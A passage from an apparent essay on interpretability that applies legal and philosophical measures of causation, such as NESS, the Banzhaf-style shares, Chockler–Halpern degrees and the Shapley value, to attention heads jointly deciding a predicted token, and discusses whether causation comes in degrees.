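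The number of gates of each kind is also uncertain because it depends on the search method. One method found almost equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while another found far more ADDER connections. Some ADDER connections are also mislabelled as AND if the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit. The researchers reduce this problem by making the two circuits about the same size, but they have to assume this balance is right.

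### Which gate is a quota of five out of seven?

If the effect is which token wins, none of the three gates describes the seven heads. An AND gate would require all seven votes, but "Paris" can win with fewer, and an OR gate would require only one, which isn't enough. An ADDER gate describes the margin correctly but has no threshold at which the answer changes.

The missing kind of gate is "$k$ of $n$", which is on when at least $k$ of its $n$ inputs are. An OR gate is the special case where $k$ is 1, and an AND gate is the case where $k$ equals $n$. In a toy model by Chen and colleagues, two heads each output 1, and the next step adds these outputs. This step is an AND gate if it turns on only when the sum reaches 2, and an OR gate if it turns on when the sum reaches 1. With more heads, a threshold between 1 and the number of heads gives a $k$-of-$n$ gate.

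Testing one input at a time fails for such a gate. With seven votes and a quota of five, noising one head leaves six votes, so "Paris" still wins. Denoising one head in a run with no votes gives a total of one, so "Lyon" still wins. Neither test finds any of the seven heads, so combining their results doesn't help.

A step-by-step search finds some of them, but it treats identical heads differently. Suppose the search goes through heads 1 to 7 in order, discards any head that doesn't change the winning token, and leaves discarded heads in their altered state:

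- Noising discards heads 1 and 2, which leaves five votes. Removing any other head would now change the answer, so it keeps heads 3 to 7.
- Denoising restores heads 1 to 4 without changing the answer, so it discards them. Restoring any other head would now make "Paris" win, so it keeps heads 5 to 7.

Under the classification rule of Chen and colleagues, heads 3 and 4 would belong to an AND gate, heads 5 to 7 to an ADDER gate, and heads 1 and 2 to no gate, even though all seven heads do the same thing. A different search order would give them different labels. Their own experiments partly avoid this problem because they measure changes in the output probabilities, which are graded. With fixed votes and a low enough cut-off, each of the seven heads would then count as an ADDER input.

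You can build the five-of-seven gate by making an AND gate for each of the 21 groups of five heads and joining them with an OR gate. This has the same form as Mackie's formula "$AX$ or $Y$", since each AND gate represents a minimal sufficient set. A shorter description is an ADDER gate followed by a threshold of five, which makes it obvious that the heads are interchangeable.

The experiment that matches the NESS test is to denoise heads in groups, restoring their recorded outputs from the original run while preventing the other heads from responding. If restoring heads 1 to 5 produces "Paris" but restoring only heads 2 to 5 produces "Lyon", then head 1 was necessary for the sufficiency of a set of votes that the heads actually cast.

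## Measuring how much each head contributed

An interpreter learns little from a test that nearly every head passes, and under Wright's "at least" description even a vote of 0.001 can pass. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, describe a similar problem in science. One map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links. You could correctly list over 100 causes of obesity in a particular place and still not understand why the rate there had risen.

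This shows that a list of causes isn't enough, but the list may still be right. The natural reply is to keep the yes-or-no test and add a measure of how much each cause contributed.

In Braham and van Hees's example of a committee with a quota of 51, the members with 35 and 20 votes are both critical in the set they form, so within this set neither was more of a cause than the other, even though one had more votes. But one factor can be critical in more sufficient sets than another, and we can count those sets.

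### Four ways to count

Let $c_h$ be the number of sufficient sets in which head $h$ is critical, $m_h$ the number of minimal sufficient sets that contain it, and $w$ the number of all sufficient sets. The measure that Braham and van Hees favour is the head's share of all critical memberships:

$$\beta_h = \frac{c_h}{\sum_j c_j}$$

It is closely related to the Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power. They also considered a share of memberships in minimal sets, $m_h / \sum_j m_j$, but rejected it.

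Felsenthal and Machover prefer an absolute measure, which divides a head's critical memberships by the number of sufficient sets:

$$\gamma_h = \frac{c_h}{w}$$

A fourth measure, which Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004, counts changes rather than sets. Halpern gives a factor's degree as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the factor critical. In the election won 11–0, $k$ is 5, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six voters on the winning side has a degree of 1. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

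For the seven equal heads with a quota of five, there are 29 sufficient sets. Each head is critical in 15 of them, so there are 105 critical memberships in total. The results are:

- Each head's share is 15/105, or 1/7. Its share of minimal sets is also 1/7.
- Its absolute measure is 15/29, or about 0.52.
- Its Chockler–Halpern degree is 1/3, because a researcher has to ablate two other heads before this one becomes critical.

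You can read the absolute measure as a probability. If a researcher tosses a coin for each head to decide whether to ablate it, and "Paris" still wins, there is a 52% chance that head 1 is both present and critical.

Changing the quota shows how the measures differ:

| Quota | Share of critical memberships | Absolute measure | Chockler–Halpern degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/7 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/7 | 15/29 (0.52) | 1/3 |
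| 3 | 1/7 | 5/33 (0.15) | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1/7 | 1/127 (0.01) | 1/7 |

The share is always 1/7 because it only divides credit among equal heads. It doesn't distinguish a quota of seven, where every head was necessary, from a quota of one, where any head would have been enough. Felsenthal and Machover make this point with three people who all vote yes. Each has a third of the responsibility whether the rule is a simple majority or unanimity, but under unanimity each could have blocked the result alone. The absolute measure is 1/2 under majority rule and 1 under unanimity.

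### The five-person committee

Braham and van Hees rejected the count of minimal sets because of an example in which all five members of a committee vote for $x$. The committee chooses $x$ if voter 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four do. One head with a vote of 3 and four heads with votes of 1 would have the same structure if the quota were 3.

Voter 1 is sufficient alone, so it belongs to only one minimal set. Each of the other four voters belongs to three, since there are three ways to choose two partners from the remaining three. There are 13 memberships in total, so voter 1 gets a share of 1/13 and each of the others gets 3/13. This is clearly backwards, because voter 1 can achieve alone what takes three of the others.

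Counting critical memberships corrects this. Voter 1 is critical in the 11 sets that contain it and at most two of the others, while each of the others is still critical in only three sets. The shares are therefore 11/23 for voter 1 and 3/23 for each of the others.

Braham and van Hees therefore base their measure on the weak NESS test instead of the strong one. Both tests classify all five voters as causes, but they give different sets to count.

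In the same example, the Chockler–Halpern degree is 1/3 for every voter. Voter 1 becomes critical if two of the others change their votes, and voter 2 becomes critical if voter 1 and one other voter change theirs. Both take two changes, so the degree doesn't reflect that only voter 1 could have produced the result alone.

### The voter who gains weight and loses share

Felsenthal and Machover show that the share of critical memberships can also give bad rankings. Suppose seven voters have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, the quota is 11, and everyone votes yes. The voter with 6 votes is critical in all 33 sufficient sets. The seven voters have 69 critical memberships in total, so that voter's share is 33/69, or 11/23.

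If the largest voter takes over the vote of a voter who had only one, it has 7 votes. There are then 34 sufficient sets, counting separately those that differ only in whether they include the voter left without a vote. The largest voter is critical in all 34, and there are 72 critical memberships across all voters, so its share is 17/36. This is slightly smaller than before (47.2% instead of 47.8%), although the largest voter cast more votes for the same result.

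The largest voter scores 1 on the absolute measure both before and after the purchase, because the proposal could not have passed without its votes. Its share fell because the purchase changed how often the other voters were critical. The absolute score of the voter with 5 votes fell from 31/33 to 15/17, while that of each remaining small voter rose from 1/33 to 1/17.

Felsenthal and Machover still think shares may be useful when an authority has to divide a fixed reward or penalty, but that they should be calculated from the absolute measure. They add that the paradox would also arise for polluters, so a firm could reduce its fine by taking over a smaller polluter and dumping that firm's toxin as well as its own.

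The paradox disappears, however, if we divide contributions into equal units, as Braham and van Hees do in their river example. Each of the five half-litre discharges is critical in four sets, so the firms' shares are 16/20 and 4/20, in proportion to what they dumped. If we divide the votes in the paradox the same way, the largest voter's share rises from 6/16 to 7/16.

### Measuring votes of 4, 4, 4 and 1

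Whether votes are treated as whole or divided also matters for the heads with votes of 4, 4, 4 and 1. If each head counts as a whole unit, the small one fails the NESS test with a quota of 8 but passes with a quota of 8.5, because two of the larger heads reach 8 without it but fall short of 8.5, and its vote makes up the difference.

With a quota of 8, there are eight sufficient sets. Each large head is critical in four of them, and the small head in none. With a quota of 8.5, any three heads are enough, so there are five sufficient sets, and every head is critical in three of them.

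The small head's share therefore jumps from 0 to 1/4, the same as each large head's, although it supplies only 1/13 of the total vote in both cases. The absolute measure and the Chockler–Halpern degree jump too:

| Measure | Large head, quota 8 | Small head, quota 8 | Large head, quota 8.5 | Small head, quota 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of critical memberships | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Absolute measure | 1/2 | 0 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
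| Chockler–Halpern degree | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of the total vote | 4/13 | 1/13 | 4/13 | 1/13 |

Dividing the votes into equal units removes the jump in the share of critical memberships. With a quota of 8, there are 13 interchangeable units, and the small head has one of them, so its share is 1/13. With a quota of 8.5, the units have to be half as large, but the small head has 2 of the 26, which is the same share. So if we accept Wright's "at least" description and count critical memberships among equal units, each head's share of them is its share of the total vote.

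Even if votes can be divided, the Chockler–Halpern degree still doesn't measure the size of a head's vote, because it depends on how many heads have to change. With a quota of 8, a researcher can make the small head critical by ablating one large head and scaling another down from 4 to 3. That takes two changes, so the small head has a degree of 1/3. A head with a vote of 0.001 in its place would also have a degree of 1/3.

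Halpern acknowledges this weakness with an example in which one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both can split their votes. The second voter has a degree of 1/2, and would still have it with 1 vote against the other's 1,000. He calls this "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests alternatives, such as giving some changes more weight or counting how many different changes would make the factor critical. Counting changes would give the second voter a degree of 3/8, because three of the eight possible changes to the first voter's votes make the second voter critical.

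### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total among the parties who produced it. Imagine that the heads join one at a time, and record how much the result changes when head $h$ joins. The Shapley value is the average of this change over every possible order:

$$\phi_h = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(B \cup \{h\}) - v(B)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of heads, $B$ is the set of heads that joined before $h$, and $v$ is whatever result the researcher wants to divide.

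Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, point out that NESS and the Shapley value use the same information differently. A candidate passes the NESS test if it makes the difference in at least one scenario, whereas its Shapley value is the average difference it makes across all scenarios. Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value for dividing legal liability, partly because it satisfies attractive mathematical conditions.

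For heads, the choice of $v$ matters more than the averaging. If $v$ is the margin, a head with a fixed vote changes the margin by that vote in every order, so its Shapley value equals its vote. If $v$ is 1 when "Paris" wins and 0 when it loses, the jump returns, and the small head's Shapley value goes from 0 with a quota of 8 to 1/4 with a quota of 8.5.

The Shapley value is more useful if $v$ is the probability of "Paris", with "Lyon" as the only rival. With a quota of 8, the small head raises the probability by very little if it joins first, but by about 23 percentage points if it joins after two large heads. On average across all joining orders, it accounts for about 7% of the total increase with a quota of either 8 or 8.5. The Shapley value is therefore a sensible way to divide a probability, which doesn't rise by equal amounts as votes are added.

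Braham and van Hees decided against basing their measure on the Shapley value. The Shapley value must be additive, meaning that a party's value in two combined games is the sum of its values in each. They see no reason to expect this of causation, since combining two games creates a new causal structure. Their objection has little force against using the Shapley value to divide a logit or a margin among heads. The margin is one logit minus another, and a head's vote is its contribution to the first minus its contribution to the second, so additivity holds for the quantities that the model calculates.

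### Which measure should a researcher report?

For most purposes, the vote itself is the best measure of how much a head contributed. It measures how much the head added to the margin on this text, and it doesn't depend on how the other votes are divided among heads. A researcher should report it in logits, because shares of the total can mislead when some heads vote against "Paris". If the votes are +4, +1 and −1, the total is +4, so the largest head's share is 100% and the next head's is 25%.

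A head's vote doesn't show whether the model would have made the same prediction without that head. A researcher can show this by reporting the quota or the number $k$ from the Chockler–Halpern degree. In the "Paris" example, "each head added 1 logit, and the prediction depends on any one of them only after two others are removed" is more informative than a degree of 1/3.

The absolute measure is useful for finding how often a head would be decisive if others failed at random. A researcher can calculate it for many heads by recording how many sets reach each total, not just whether any set does. The share of critical memberships is harder to justify because it is useful for dividing a fixed amount of credit, which nobody needs to do with attention heads.

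Backup heads complicate every measure that uses imagined ablations. For example, head A may have an idle backup, head B. If the researcher runs the ablations and lets B respond, each head is critical in one set and has a share of 1/2. If the researcher uses the recorded votes instead, A has a share of 1 and B has a share of 0, and only this result describes the original run.

### Does causation come in degrees?

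Some philosophers would deny that any of these numbers measures a degree of causation, because they think causation has no degrees. The simplest argument is that something either is a cause or isn't, just as someone either is or isn't pregnant. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, replies that this doesn't follow, because a belief either is justified or isn't but can still be more or less justified.

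Sartorio gives a better argument in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*. Suppose you cook a dish with black beans and cilantro. The beans are a main ingredient, but any other beans would have done. You need only a little cilantro, but no other herb could replace it. The beans are closer to being sufficient for the dish, while the cilantro is closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributed more, and concludes that the question makes no sense.

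This conflict can't arise among heads with fixed votes and a single rival. A head with a larger vote is closer to reaching the quota alone, and making it critical never takes more ablations than making a head with a smaller vote critical. The two heads may tie on one criterion, but the head with the smaller vote can't rank higher on either.

When a token has several rivals, a head with a larger effect on the logits can have a smaller share of the critical memberships. A head's membership in a winning set is critical if removing the head would make the token lose. Suppose that without heads A, B and C, token X trails Y by 3.5 logits and Z by 0.3. Heads A and C each lower Y's logit by 4, and head B lowers Z's by 0.5, so X wins if all three are present. A's effect is eight times as large as B's, but C could replace A. No other head could replace B, and Z would win without it. A alone would leave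 X 0.3 logits behind Z, while B alone would leave X 3.5 logits behind Y. Yet B has 3/5 of the critical memberships and A has 1/5.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that we don't need degrees of causation even where they seem natural. If one person's waste pollutes a lake more than another's, we can say the first person caused more of the pollution without saying they were more of a cause of it. Likewise, a head with a vote of 4 caused more of the margin than a head with a vote of 1.

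That answer doesn't work for an effect that doesn't come in amounts, such as a death or the fact that "Paris" won. For these cases, Baron and colleagues propose "cutting out the middleman". Instead of calling one factor more of a cause because it was closer to being necessary, we can just say that it was closer to being necessary.

They also argue that no single ranking could combine all the relevant features. They use their own paper as an example: one author might have had the guiding idea, another put in the most hours and a third written most of the words. They appeal to Arrow's theorem about voting, which shows that no method of combining several rankings into one can always meet a few reasonable conditions, including that no single ranking always decides the result.

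Illari and colleagues reply that degrees don't have to be unique to be useful. Nutritionists disagree about how to score a healthy diet, but people can still use the scores. They also cite experiments in which people's ratings of causes vary systematically. When a team needs only one high score to win a cooking contest, for example, people rate each of three high scorers as less of a cause than a lone high scorer. The Chockler–Halpern degree predicts such ratings closely.

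Baron and colleagues suspect that such ratings may express people's confidence that something was a cause. But Illari and colleagues point out that in one of the studies Baron and colleagues rely on, some participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause. This is good evidence that people think of causes as stronger or weaker, but it doesn't show which measure a researcher should use for a network.

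Baron and colleagues seem right that a separate degree of causation adds nothing for attention heads. Once a researcher has reported that A's effect was large but replaceable and B's was small but necessary, giving each head a single number would only hide that difference. Illari and colleagues could accept that report too, since they don't ask for a unique measure. Anyone who gives a head a "degree of causation" of 1/3 has to say how they calculated it, because 1/3 could be the Chockler–Halpern degree of one of the seven equal heads, or a large head's share of the critical memberships when the votes are 4, 4, 4 and 1 and the quota is 8.
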